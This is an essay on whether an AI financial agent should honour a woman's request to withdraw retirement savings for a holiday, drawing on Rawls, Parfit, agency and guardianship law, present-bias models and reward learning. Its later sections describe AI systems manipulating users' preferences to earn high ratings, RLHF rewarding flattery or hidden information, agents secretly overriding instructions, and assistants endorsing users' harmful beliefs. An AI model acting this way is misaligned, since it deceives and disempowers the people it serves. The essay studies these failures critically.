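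If Rawls is right, an adviser to one person has an easier job than a trustee. A trustee who sets a unitrust payout must decide what is fair between the widow and her children, and adding up their benefits can't settle that. The woman's adviser would only have to find what makes her life go best overall, not how to share the benefits fairly between her forties and her seventies.

Yet Rawls also describes something very like impartiality within a life, which he calls responsibility to self. The person at one time "must not be able to complain about actions of the person at another time". On this view, the woman at 67 has no complaint if her choice at 40 was reasonable given what she could have known then, even if the markets or her health later made it look bad. The Court of Appeal judged National Westminster Bank by a similar standard.

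This test would rule out a withdrawal made without knowing about the tax. Once she knew the figures, it would permit either going on the holiday or staying at home, because she could defend either choice at 67, particularly if her father had died in the meantime. Rawls says that, other things equal, people should arrange the early part of life to permit a happy later one. This favours saving, but he does not say how much weight it should carry.

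### Parfit's argument for caring less

Derek Parfit thought Sidgwick's requirement was a mistake. His early essay *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) distinguished two relations between a person now and the same person later. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a trait of character. Continuity is a chain of such links. At 67 the woman may remember nothing of a particular Tuesday when she was 40, but there is still continuity of memory if on every day in between she could remember the day before.

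In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argued that personal identity involves no deep fact beyond physical and psychological relations like these. He also argued that connectedness and continuity are what give people a reason for special concern about their own futures. Connectedness comes in degrees, and it nearly always weakens over several decades. Parfit argued that it cannot be irrational to care less about something when one of the grounds for caring about it has weakened. So the woman may rationally care less about herself at 67 than about herself next year.

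The obvious reply is that all the years ahead are equally hers. Parfit accepted this but thought it trivial. Suppose he leaves most of his money to his children, and his distant cousins demand equal shares because they and the children are equally his relatives. In one sense they are, since "relative" has no degrees, but nobody would think this entitles the cousins to as much as the children. In his view, the fact that the years are equally hers likewise doesn't show that they deserve equal weight.

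Weaker connectedness can justify withdrawing the money for the holiday only if it greatly reduces her concern for her older self. She must choose between $13,600 now and about $58,200 at 67, both in today's money. If a dollar would be equally useful to her at either age, taking the money now makes sense only if she gives a dollar at 67 less than 23% of the weight of a dollar today (13,600 ÷ 58,200). If the savings grew at 3% a year instead of 5%, the threshold would be about 39%. Someone who cared half as much about her older self as about her present one would leave the account alone in both cases. Parfit admitted that a view like his needs some account of when a discount is too steep.

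Parfit's discount also changes little over short periods but becomes large over decades. A person's links with herself tomorrow are not much closer than her links with herself next month, and perhaps not very much closer than those with herself next year, but they are far closer than her links with herself in 40 years. His argument therefore gives little support to present bias, the habit of giving extra weight to immediate costs and benefits, which leads people to abandon plans when it is time to act. A woman who always intends to start saving next month cannot justify the delay by saying that next month's self is almost a stranger. If Benthall and Shekman's adviser corrected only for present bias, Parfit would have no objection on this ground. If it also removed all discounting over 27 years, it would be following Sidgwick's view instead.

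### When imprudence becomes a wrong to someone

Parfit still objected to people ruining their own old age. His example was a boy who starts smoking, knowing and hardly caring that it may kill him painfully 50 years later. If this is no longer irrational, Parfit argued, it is morally wrong, because people should not do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others. He compared future selves to future generations, who "have no vote" and cannot defend themselves. The philosopher Bernard Williams, reviewing the book for the London Review of Books, observed that feckless readers who had hoped for liberation would be disappointed, because Parfit still condemned imprudence, now as immoral.

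Parfit suggested two explanations for why great imprudence is wrong. The first is that it increases total suffering, which is bad whoever suffers. The second is that people have special obligations to their future selves, like those they have to their children, patients or clients. This second explanation closely resembles fiduciary law, except that the woman is the fiduciary. She would owe the duty to herself at 67, and her agent would be helping her carry it out or break it.

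Parfit held that autonomy does not include a right to impose great harm on oneself for no good reason, and that others should prevent this, even by coercion. He conceded that two familiar objections still have force: it is better if people learn from their own mistakes, and outsiders have more trouble knowing what is a mistake. His argument also applies less clearly to the holiday than to the smoking. If the woman has other savings, the holiday will leave her only somewhat less comfortable at 67, and she may have an excellent reason to go. The argument would be stronger if she planned to spend everything she had and live her last 20 years in poverty.

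Using Parfit to protect the older woman raises a further difficulty, because if she is like a separate person, so is the younger one. Parfit asks whether it is fair to impose a hardship on a child for the sake of the adult the child will become. Most people think it cannot be unfair, since the same person benefits. But someone who accepts his view of identity can more easily object that only the child's adult self benefits, much as if the benefit went to a younger brother. In *Comments*, Parfit (1986) likewise treated compensation within one life as just as problematic as compensation between different people. An agent that withheld the holiday would then be taking from the 40-year-old to give to somebody else, like a trustee who cut the widow's income too far for her children's sake.

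(Parfit noticed that the same view could lead somewhere quite different. If the boundaries between lives are less deep, fairness may matter less both within lives and between them, and it may be enough to aim for the best total. An adviser would then be back to asking what does the woman most good over her life.)

### Replies to Parfit

Some philosophers accept that imprudence can be wrong but doubt that it wrongs a future self. *Summary of discussion* (Dennett, 1982) records a debate in which Daniel Dennett suggested that imprudence is immoral to the extent that society has to pay for it. Parfit answered that adding to the sum of suffering is open to moral criticism even when no one else is affected, and Rorty questioned whether a criticism of imprudence has to be about either irrationality or immorality. If Dennett is right, the people with a grievance about the holiday are the taxpayers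 who may have to support the woman at 67, and a system whose job is to serve her would have no special reason to argue on their behalf.

*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, a paper forthcoming in the journal *Inquiry*, reports Korsgaard's more fundamental objection that Parfit leaves out the practical side of identity, the way a person holds her life together by making commitments and carrying them out. The woman who opened a retirement account was already acting as someone who would one day be 67, and she could not have made sense of the deposits otherwise. On Korsgaard's view, the woman herself must decide at 40 whether to go on with that plan.

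The *Inquiry* paper sides with Parfit. In its main example, a recovered alcoholic's adult child is likely to become an alcoholic too and to suffer for it 50 years later. The paper argues that a parent who steers the child away from drink does nothing wrong, because protecting the child's later self is not clearly different from protecting another person. It cites Dominic Wilkinson's argument that doctors can have a reason to protect patients' future selves from the patients' present decisions.

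The paper then considers the objection that people own all their successive selves and may shape them as they like. It replies that any decision happens at a particular time, so the 40-year-old who claims authority over her whole life is only one of those selves, and it is not obvious why her claim should override her 67-year-old self's. This is a fair point against any simple appeal to ownership, but it does not help the agent much. Somebody has to decide while the money is still there, and the 67-year-old cannot, while the company behind the agent is not one of the woman's selves.

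Parfit's argument gives the woman, and anyone advising her, a reason to take her later interests seriously even if she feels little concern for them, but it does not show that an adviser may enforce those interests. The law already allows some people to decide for an adult, and looking at their role helps answer that question.

### Agents, guardians and earlier wishes

In American law, an agent acts for another person, called the principal, and under that person's control. A broker who sells shares on a client's orders is one example. The agent must follow the principal's lawful instructions, act with reasonable care, and pass on facts the principal would want to know. The principal can generally withdraw the agent's authority at any time, even if she promised not to. Agency fits the woman's relationship with her software better than a trust does, since she still owns the account and gives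 the orders. A human agent would tell her about the $6,400, perhaps advise her against the withdrawal, and then make it if she insisted.

Agency law gives the most recent instruction priority, which matters if a user has changed her mind. In Parfit's example, a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, and then tells them to retreat. They should retreat despite the first order.

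A guardian has more power. Courts appoint guardians for adults who cannot make their own decisions, and in many American states they appoint a conservator to handle the money. Guardians and conservators may try to decide as the adult would have, which is called substituted judgment, or decide in the adult's best interests. Many American statutes put substituted judgment first and apply best interests if nobody can tell what the adult would have chosen, or if that choice would do serious harm. England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 uses best interests throughout but requires the decision-maker to consider the person's past and present wishes.

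None of this can be used to overrule the woman who wants a holiday, because she can make her own decisions. Under the English Act, an unwise decision does not by itself show a lack of capacity. An agent that overrode her would be exercising a guardian's powers without the finding of incapacity that justifies them. The agent could still use substituted judgment where she has given no instruction. If a bond in her account matured while she was in hospital, for example, it could reinvest the money as she would probably have wished.

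Some people use the law to bind themselves in advance. A woman with bipolar disorder may know that during a manic episode she will refuse treatment and spend her savings. While well, she can sign a psychiatric directive that asks doctors to treat her during the next episode even if she objects. Lawyers and doctors often call such directives Ulysses contracts, after the hero who had his crew tie him to the mast before they sailed past the Sirens. In Washington state, a person who has lost capacity can revoke such a directive only if she reserved the right to when she signed it.

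Directives of this kind show that the law will sometimes prefer one of a person's selves to another, but they favour the earlier self, and only while illness impairs the later self's judgment. If the woman had told her agent at 35 never to let her touch her pension before 60, at 40 she would be the later self, but her judgment would be intact. Parfit says most people would let her cancel the instruction. He thinks that a friend who has promised never to give a smoker cigarettes may ignore the smoker's begging, because addiction clouds judgment, but that a person of sound mind can release others from their promises.

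He imagined one possible exception. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. Only his wife can agree to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard him as a different person if he loses his ideals. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. His judgment is sound, yet she may feel that she made the promise to a young man who no longer exists, so her husband cannot release her from it. Her reaction is understandable, but it rests on love for the man she married. A software company would have a much weaker case for telling a 40-year-old customer that she was no longer the person who opened the account, and it would have a financial interest in deciding which one counted as the real customer.

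The hardest disputes about earlier wishes concern dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed the case of Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. She enjoyed music, repeatedly painted much the same picture, and turned the pages of mystery novels without following the plot. Dworkin supposed that years earlier, while fully competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He asked what doctors should do if she caught pneumonia.

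Dworkin thought they should respect the document. He distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying life and avoiding discomfort, from critical interests, which concern what makes a life as a whole a good one. Margo can still enjoy her days, but she can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. She could when she signed the document, and Dworkin held that her right to run her own life extends to the part she would spend with dementia.

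Rebecca Dresser, a specialist in law and medical ethics, answered Dworkin in a 1995 article in the *Hastings Center Report*. She doubted that most people have the settled picture of their lives that his argument depends on. People who sign advance directives also know little about what dementia will be like for them, and they cannot reconsider once they find out. She argued that doctors and the state may give priority to the interests of the patient in front of them, who is content and would die if the directive were followed. Dresser had earlier drawn on Parfit to question whether a directive from one self should control the treatment of a very different one.

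The dispute between Dworkin and Dresser does not transfer neatly to the pension. Dworkin defers to the self who can think about her life as a whole, and on the day of the withdrawal that is the 40-year-old. Dresser's argument seems more promising for the woman at 67, because it denies that a person can sign away all the interests of the later self who will live with the result. But Dresser can point to Margo enjoying her music, while anyone protecting the 67-year-old would have to rely on a forecast, because nobody can observe her when the agent has to act. She will also probably be as competent at 67 as she is now, so she will have critical interests too, and these may include having been a daughter who took her father on one last trip.

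### What remains of the duty of impartiality

Much of the trustee's role no longer applies when both beneficiaries are one competent adult. A trustee can refuse the widow because her children's rights limit hers, but the woman at 67 has no rights that limit what she may do with her money at 40. An agent therefore could not refuse the withdrawal on behalf of her older self and claim to be enforcing impartiality. It also could not copy the Massachusetts trustee who moved money between Kline's capital and income accounts. The law gave him that power, but an agent that quietly diverted part of the $20,000 back into savings would be disobeying her.

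The duty to give due regard to both sets of interests still applies, because it does not depend on anyone's right to sue. Sidgwick and Nagel would support it as part of being rational, and Parfit as part of being moral. It requires the agent to work out what the withdrawal will cost the user at 67, even though she asked only for the money. It also requires the agent to count the holiday as a real benefit, since a trustee who considered only the children would be as partial as one who considered only the widow.

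The procedural part of the duty still applies, in an altered form. The agent cannot consult the woman at 67 as a trustee would write to the children, but it can look for evidence of what she is likely to need then, including what she has said about retirement when she was not about to book a flight, and present it to her fairly before she decides. It can also give its reasons and keep a record of them, which the Rhode Island bank did not do. Under a rule like section 1009, her only good claim at 67 would be that the agent misled her or left out something material, and she could hardly prove that without knowing what it had told her.

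An AI company would have less reason than a trustee to protect the user's future interests. Fear of being sued pushes a trustee to protect later beneficiaries, but an AI company is under pressure to please the user now, because she can cancel her subscription at 40 if the agent annoys her. By the time she objects at 67, she will probably find that she consented to what the agent did.

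## Estimating what a user will later want or need

To give due regard to the woman's interests at 67, an agent has to estimate what she will want or need then. It can project her account balance from an assumed rate of return, but her wishes are harder to predict because nearly all the evidence comes from what she says and does now, when she may be giving the present too much weight.

### Plans that fail when the moment comes

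People often intend to wait for a larger reward, then take the smaller one when it is available immediately. *Behavioural Economics*, a set of university lecture slides, describes a 2007 experiment in which McClure and colleagues offered juice to very thirsty people. When offered juice immediately or twice as much in five minutes, 60% took the smaller amount. When offered juice in 20 minutes or twice as much in 25, only 30% did, although the extra wait was again five minutes.

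A person who discounted the future at a constant rate would choose the same way both times. The reversal is a sign of present bias, which economists often model by adding a second discount:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here uₜ is how well things go for the person in period t, and Uₜ is how she values the present and future together in that period. The ordinary discount factor, δ, reduces the weight of each later period a little more than the one before. The extra factor, β, reduces the weight of every period after the present by the same proportion, and it equals 1 for a person with no present bias. Benthall and Shekman's β was an ordinary discount factor, so it corresponds to δ here. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the model in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about later ones. In the 1990s David Laibson applied it to one person at different times, a step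 much like the one the trust analogy makes.

Suppose β is 0.7, δ is 1, and a task takes 6 units of effort today and brings a benefit of 8 units tomorrow. Doing it today is worth −6 + 0.7 × 8 = −0.4, so the person puts it off. When she considers doing it tomorrow instead, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the task is worth 0.7 × (−6 + 8) = 1.4 and she plans to do it. If she gets the same opportunity every day, she can go on planning and postponing indefinitely.

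In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin call people naive if they expect to keep such plans and sophisticated if they know they won't. Laibson (2018) also describes partly naive people, who expect some present bias but underestimate it. A sophisticated person might pay for a way to commit herself the day before, while the task still looks worth doing.

With a holiday, by contrast, the pleasure comes first and the cost later. O'Donoghue and Rabin give vacations as an example of activities that people with present bias tend to choose too soon. They also show that self-knowledge can make this worse. In their example, a person with a β of 0.5, who gives future rewards half weight, has one free cinema ticket and four Saturdays to use it. The films get better each week, with values of 3, 5, 8 and 13. Someone without present bias waits for the last film. A naive person plans to wait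 but gives in during week three, because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated person foresees this, and so expects that in week two she would take 5 over half of 8. She therefore goes in week one, because 3 now beats half of 5, and sees the worst film. An agent that told the woman she would probably raid her retirement account eventually might therefore encourage her to do it now.

Present bias may have little to do with her request, however. Her choice is between $13,600 now and $58,200 at 67. If she discounted future money at a long-run rate of 5% a year, the later sum would be worth about $15,600 today, and she would leave the account alone. Adding a present bias of β = 0.7 would reduce that to about $10,900, and she would take the money now. But this bias changes her choice only if her long-run rate is between about 4.1% and 5.5%. Below that range she would leave the account alone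 even with the bias, and above it she would take the money even without the bias.

The calculation also treats the holiday as immediate. If she is booking a trip for next summer, the pleasure is months away, and even a 20-minute delay in the reward made the thirsty people in the juice experiment more patient.

### Whose view should count

Even an adviser who knew the person's β exactly would need a standard for deciding whether that person should do the task. O'Donoghue and Rabin use the "long-run perspective", in which they imagine an earlier period when the person has nothing to decide and cares equally about all later periods. This amounts to setting β to 1, which makes the task worth 8 − 6 = 2. By this standard she should do the task, and her reluctance on the day is a mistake.

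Under a more demanding standard, a change is an improvement only if the person prefers it at every point in time. She values the task at 1.4 the day before, at −0.4 on the day, and at 8 the day after, when the effort is over. Because she would rather not do the task on the day itself, this standard cannot rank doing it above leaving it. O'Donoghue and Rabin think the standard is too strict, because an objection in a single period can block a change that the person would favour at virtually every other time.

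Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, base welfare on choices without asking what lies behind them. Roughly, they count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. Suppose a person would commit to a task a day ahead but refuse it on the day. Bernheim and Rangel would then leave doing the task and refusing it unranked. Some people would trust her earlier choice because she made it before temptation arose. Others would trust the later one because people fully appreciate a reward only in the moment. Bernheim and Rangel argue that her choices cannot settle which side is right.

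The last two standards give the same answer for the task but can give different answers for a treat. Suppose a treat gives her 10 units of pleasure today and leaves her 8 units worse off tomorrow, with β still at 0.7.

| Standard | Task: costs 6 today, pays 8 tomorrow | Treat: gives 10 today, costs 8 tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run view | Do it (+2) | Take it (+2) |
| Better for her at every time | No ranking (+1.4 the day before, −0.4 on the day, +8 the day after) | No ranking (+1.4 the day before, +4.4 on the day, −8 the day after) |
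| Choice-based welfare | No ranking (she chooses it in advance and refuses it on the day) | Take it (she chooses it both times) |

Under the choice-based standard, her regret about the treat does not count, because by the time she feels it she has nothing left to choose. For the same reason, the woman at 67 has no say about the holiday. If a change must instead be better for her at every age, she can object at 67 to almost anything that costs her money, and at 40 to almost any saving. An agent that used this second standard would rarely have any advice to give.

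Bernheim and Rangel let an analyst discard choices that people made while confused or manipulated, if the analyst openly defends doing so. A request the woman made without knowing about the $6,400 tax would be a good candidate for discarding. An informed choice would still count, even if it was bad for her. An agent could instead try to measure her well-being directly, but Bernheim argues elsewhere that such measures have serious conceptual problems.

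### Learning from what people do

The agent would also have to work out her preferences and her β. One approach is inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes someone's behaviour and infers the goals that best explain it. Most versions assume that the person pursues those goals well, apart from random slips. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that such a program would misjudge the preferences of someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. It might still predict the person's smoking accurately.

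Evans and colleagues wrote a program that estimates a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. It multiplies the value of a reward d days away by 1/(1 + kd), where k measures impatience, instead of discounting with β and δ. A person whose k is 1 prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days.

They tested the program on a simulated person choosing where to eat. In one scenario, she takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. This could be random error, or she could be naive, meaning that she preferred the café and didn't expect to be tempted. In another scenario, she is sophisticated, meaning that she expects the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Given data in which she ate doughnuts on two occasions out of three, the program still assigned a 59% probability to her preferring the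 café. A version that didn't account for present bias inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as random error.

People reasoned in much the same way. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people these routes, along with earlier trips that suggested she liked the café. The participants rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. But when the researchers added a closed noodle bar, the long route could also mean that she wanted noodles and didn't know the bar had shut.

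The woman's bank records could be just as ambiguous. Suppose she has set up a monthly payment into her savings three times and cancelled it each time. She may want to save but repeatedly give in to temptation, or her rent may have gone up. An agent could often find out by asking her.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a company that infers what its users want from their behaviour alone. They compare it to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, an impulsive part of the user's mind sometimes moves on to the next post or video before a more thoughtful part can decide whether to stop. They count only the thoughtful part's preferences as the user's real ones. They also assume that the company wants only to make its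 users happy, so any harm comes from misunderstanding them.

Suppose each video takes time worth 1 to the user. It gives her 2 in return until she has had enough, which happens after five videos on average, and nothing after that. If impulse carries her on after half of all videos, she watches about one more than she wants, so she sees six and gains 4. If the company makes the videos more compulsive, so that impulse carries her on after 80% of them, she sees nine and gains only 1. At 85%, the average visit would leave her worse off, and she would stop opening the app if she realised this. If the company instead kept the impulse at 50% and made the videos better, so that she had enough only after eight, it would also record nine videos, but she would gain 7.

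Kleinberg and colleagues think companies can separate the two cases by combining models like theirs with small amounts of other data. An AI company that judged its agent by how often users came back or accepted its suggestions would need such data too.

### What behaviour cannot reveal

More observation does not solve the problem by itself. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a planner p, which turns her wants into actions and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). They prove that any behaviour is compatible with any R, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants.

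The woman's withdrawal therefore fits a person who values the holiday and is acting sensibly, one who values her retirement more but has given in to temptation, or even one who wants to be poor at 67 and made every deposit by mistake. All three accounts can be consistent with everything she would ever do, so even an agent that could predict her perfectly could not tell which was true by watching her. Its mistakes could also be serious, because whatever policy it follows, there is some possible R under which its shortfall is at least half the largest that any policy could have.

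Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't help resolve this ambiguity. If a reasonable account explains what someone does, so does the opposite account, in which she wants the reverse of everything and her planner reverses it back. The opposite account takes only slightly more information to describe. Some absurd accounts are probably even simpler than the reasonable one, because an accurate description of human biases would be complicated.

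Estimating what a user wants also requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. People make them about each other all the time. Evans and colleagues made them when they limited their program to a few kinds of error, and Kleinberg and colleagues did when they treated the preferences of the thoughtful part of the mind as the user's real ones. The long-run view also depends on one, because it treats a β below 1 as an error rather than part of what the person wants.

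An agent might assume that hardly anyone wants to be poor in old age, and that what the woman said about retirement last winter is better evidence of what she will later want than what she says when she is about to buy a flight. Her records would then be informative, but only because the agent's developers had made those assumptions.

Even reasonable assumptions can leave much about a user's preferences undetermined. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers people whose discounting produces reversals like the one in the juice experiment. It finds that inverse reinforcement learning generally cannot infer enough about their preferences to identify the best course of action for them. Asking people directly provides more evidence, but Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which people's assessments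 of their own values changed with the order of the questions. The woman may give one answer if the agent first asks about her father and another if it first asks about her pension.

### Agents that change what their users want

These methods treat the user's preferences as something to discover, but an agent that advises her for 27 years will probably also change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she asks it for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She would end up content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

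Carroll and colleagues model changing preferences by letting the reward function change over time, partly in response to what the AI system does. They compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, and find a serious weakness in each.

One rule is to evaluate each moment by the preferences the person has at that moment. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one at −100. Seeing it would make him a believer, and he would then rate each further one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that follows this rule gets the highest total rating by converting him.

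Judging everything by Bob's initial preferences would protect him, but it would also stop people from changing their minds for good reasons. It also doesn't always prevent harmful influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that served that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he came to hate it.

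Another rule uses the person's final preferences. It comes closest to asking what the woman will think at 67, and it seems sensible because people often learn from experience. But it gives no weight to what she thought before then, so a system can score well by changing her mind. Carroll and colleagues compare the rule to standard RLHF, which can reward a model for flattering its raters or hiding information from them. Waiting longer for her judgment would reveal more of the consequences, but it would also give the system more time to influence that judgment.

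Carroll and colleagues' own proposal allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as inaction according to every set of preferences the person could come to have. Like the requirement that a change be better for the person at every time, it often leaves inaction as the only acceptable option. People would also dispute what inaction means in the retirement case, because if the agent did nothing, the woman might leave the money where it was or log in and withdraw it herself.

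Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on this work but regard some influence as natural and unavoidable. They want a system to pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five constraints, one of which is reflective endorsement, meaning a person's approval of a choice on later or fuller consideration. They write τ for the whole course of events, including what the system does and how the user changes, and θ_T for her preferences at the end. The constraint is:

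D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε

D measures how dissatisfied the user is when she looks back with her final preferences. It is high if she would have preferred some readily available alternative. ε is the most dissatisfaction the system may leave her with.

The result depends on when the course of events ends. The woman might be delighted with the holiday at 41, regret it at 67 and be glad of it again at 85. Kanwal and Tran use a single end date for simplicity and mention that a system could require approval over a longer period instead. The choice also helps shape θ_T, so she might come to approve of whichever option she took. Both the holiday and the saving would then satisfy the constraint, so the constraint would not help her choose.

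The agent could also influence the approval by which it is judged. Suppose dissatisfaction runs from 0 to 10 and ε is 3. Without persuasion from the agent, the woman would look back at 67 and rate her dissatisfaction with the withdrawal at 5, so the agent would fail. But if it had spent the intervening years telling her that she needs very little to be happy, she might rate it at 2, and the agent would pass even though she was no richer. This behaviour could emerge without anyone designing it. If developers rewarded agents for low scores, training could favour whatever lowered them, and persuasion may be easier than good financial advice.

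Kanwal and Tran try to prevent this by limiting the system's influence on the user's preferences. They compare her expected preferences under the system with those she would have had under some baseline, and limit both the gap at each moment and the total of the gaps over time. Another constraint forbids the system from making her factual beliefs less accurate. Together, these constraints would rule out lies and heavy persuasion, but they might still permit an agent that sent her photographs of the trip every year and mentioned her balance only when she asked.

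How strict these constraints are depends on choices that Kanwal and Tran deliberately leave open, including the baseline, the limits and how to measure a change in preferences. They suggest that an educational system might use a human tutor as its baseline. For the woman, the equivalent would be a human financial adviser, who would also influence her over 27 years, and someone would have to decide how much of that influence was acceptable.

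### What a weight between now and later would mean

The β–δ model makes it possible to say what an adviser would be weighing. Suppose the adviser gives a weight of λ to the long-run view and 1 − λ to the person's view at the moment of choice. The task from the earlier example is then worth:

(1 − λ)(−0.4) + λ(2)

This is positive once λ exceeds one sixth. Setting λ to one sixth has the same effect as replacing her β of 0.7 with 0.75, so choosing λ means choosing how much of her present bias to correct.

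For the holiday, suppose again that the woman has a β of 0.7 and a long-run discount rate of 5%. In her present view, withdrawing the money leaves her about $2,700 better off, and in the long-run view about $2,000 worse off. An adviser would recommend the withdrawal until λ reached about 57%. One that weighted the two views equally would tell her to go, and one that gave 60% to the long-run view would tell her to stay. (These figures value the trip at exactly the money she spends on it, and treat a dollar as equally useful to her at 40 and at 67. A last holiday with her father could be worth far more.)

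The duty of impartiality does not determine λ. "Due regard" for both views might suggest 50%, but a λ of 100% could equally be called impartial, because the long-run view already counts the woman at 40 as fully as the woman at 67. The percentages in trust law, such as the 4% in *Chesterfield* or a unitrust's payout, do not help set λ either, because none of them measures how far an adviser should depart from a person's own judgment about her money.

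A trustee who had no figure for the weight λ could look to the settlor's purposes, but here those are the woman's own purposes, which the agent was already trying to estimate. The agent can at least check whether the weight matters. If β is 0.7 and her long-run discount rate is below about 4.1% or above about 5.5%, both views favour the same choice, so the advice is the same for any value of λ.

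## How AI assistants now treat present requests and later interests

An AI assistant can balance a user's present requests against their later interests in a way that nobody chose. Its behaviour depends on the text it learned from, its developer's rules and its training on people's ratings. The ratings are the most likely source of any bias towards present requests.

### How ratings reward the moment

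In RLHF, the developer shows a rater two responses to the same message and asks which is better. Suppose the message is the woman's request for $20,000. Response A wishes her a wonderful trip and starts the withdrawal. Response B first tells her about the $6,400 in tax and asks whether she has other savings. From many such comparisons, the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each response a score r that predicts the raters' choices. The usual formula is:

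P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

If 60% of raters prefer A, its score will be about 0.41 higher than B's. The developer then trains the assistant to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of A over B by e^((r_A − r_B)/c), where r_A and r_B are the two scores and c is the strength of the penalty. With c at 0.1, an assistant that used to give the two responses equally often would end up giving A about 98% of the time, even though only 60% of raters preferred it.

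This calculation leaves out the woman's tax bill and her balance at 67. Neither would affect the rater, who will have moved on to other comparisons long before they arrive. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) call this fault "alignment myopia", which they define as a narrow focus on immediate preferences with too little attention to longer-term consequences. In their view, developers who rely on ratings assume that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them over time.

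Developers could instead ask people later, but the answers would be hard to use. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a credit-assignment problem, meaning that it is hard to tell which of many earlier actions led to a result. If the woman is short of money at 67, the cause could be the agent's reply about the holiday, a later reply about her mortgage, a divorce or a bad decade for shares. A developer can collect a rating on every response within seconds, but would learn how her retirement turned out only once, 27 years later, when the model that advised her was long out of use. Training tends to follow the more plentiful signal, which here is the immediate ratings. Denton and colleagues add that long-term studies usually appear after a model's release and seldom influence how developers train the next one.

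Ratings need not favour the present, though. A rater who knows about the 10% tax on early withdrawals may well prefer the response that mentions it, and training would then reward foresight. Ratings fail to reflect only the later effects that raters do not foresee or care about. This suggests that the bias toward the present should be weakest where the prudent answer is common knowledge and strongest where a pleasing answer causes harm slowly or where raters cannot see it.

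Some ratings come from users themselves, and there is evidence that users approve of conversations that may not be good for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, to find exchanges that could weaken users' control over their own beliefs and choices. In some, Claude endorsed a user's belief that other people were persecuting them. In others, it wrote an entire sensitive personal message, which the user then seemed to send word for word. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people discussed relationships or lifestyle. Exchanges with the potential to weaken users' control also became more common over time.

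Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more of this potential for harm. Training on those ratings could reinforce the behaviour that worries Sharma and colleagues. But they measured only the potential for harm, and did not follow users to see what happened to them. The link with approval is also only a correlation. People who want agreement may both get more of it from the assistant and rate it more highly.

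### Why engagement is a separate problem

A company could have this problem without wanting to keep anyone on its app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, for example, a well-meaning company misreads what its users want. Deliberately optimising for engagement, such as time spent or return visits, is a different fault and needs a different remedy.

Denton and colleagues draw a lesson from recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts or videos to show people. Platforms optimised early versions for clicks, views and likes. When they realised that these measures often diverged from users' longer-term interests, many began to optimise for "long-term value". But they mostly measured it by whether users kept coming back, which can reward addictive products as easily as useful ones.

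Using longer-term signals is therefore not enough. A company could check whether the woman still subscribes a year after her holiday, but that would measure its own revenue, not the state of her pension. Anderson and colleagues list usage-based pricing and retention targets among the commercial pressures that add to the effect of ratings.

The two faults can also produce different behaviour. A one-line answer to a student's homework question may please the student and stop them from learning, but it does little to keep them on the app. An assistant built for engagement might draw the conversation out, whether or not the student liked it.

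### Setting a goal against a preference

Most tests of sycophancy check whether a model will agree with something false or excuse bad behaviour. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) introduces a test closer to the woman's situation. The test, GoalPref-Bench, has 250 scenarios in which a person's long-term goal conflicts with what the person would like now. In one scenario, a person likes extreme workouts, but slower training would avoid injury.

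OpenAI's model GPT-4o wrote the scenarios to a fixed plan. Each one includes the person's circumstances, a goal the person "genuinely" wants to achieve, a preference that conflicts with it, and facts the person does not know, such as costs or timescales. The assistant's assigned job is always to serve the goal, but the scenario also includes reasons to please the person instead, including better reviews and customer retention. A version for the woman might include the goal of retiring comfortably at 67, a preference for spending $20,000 now, and the tax as the fact she does not know.

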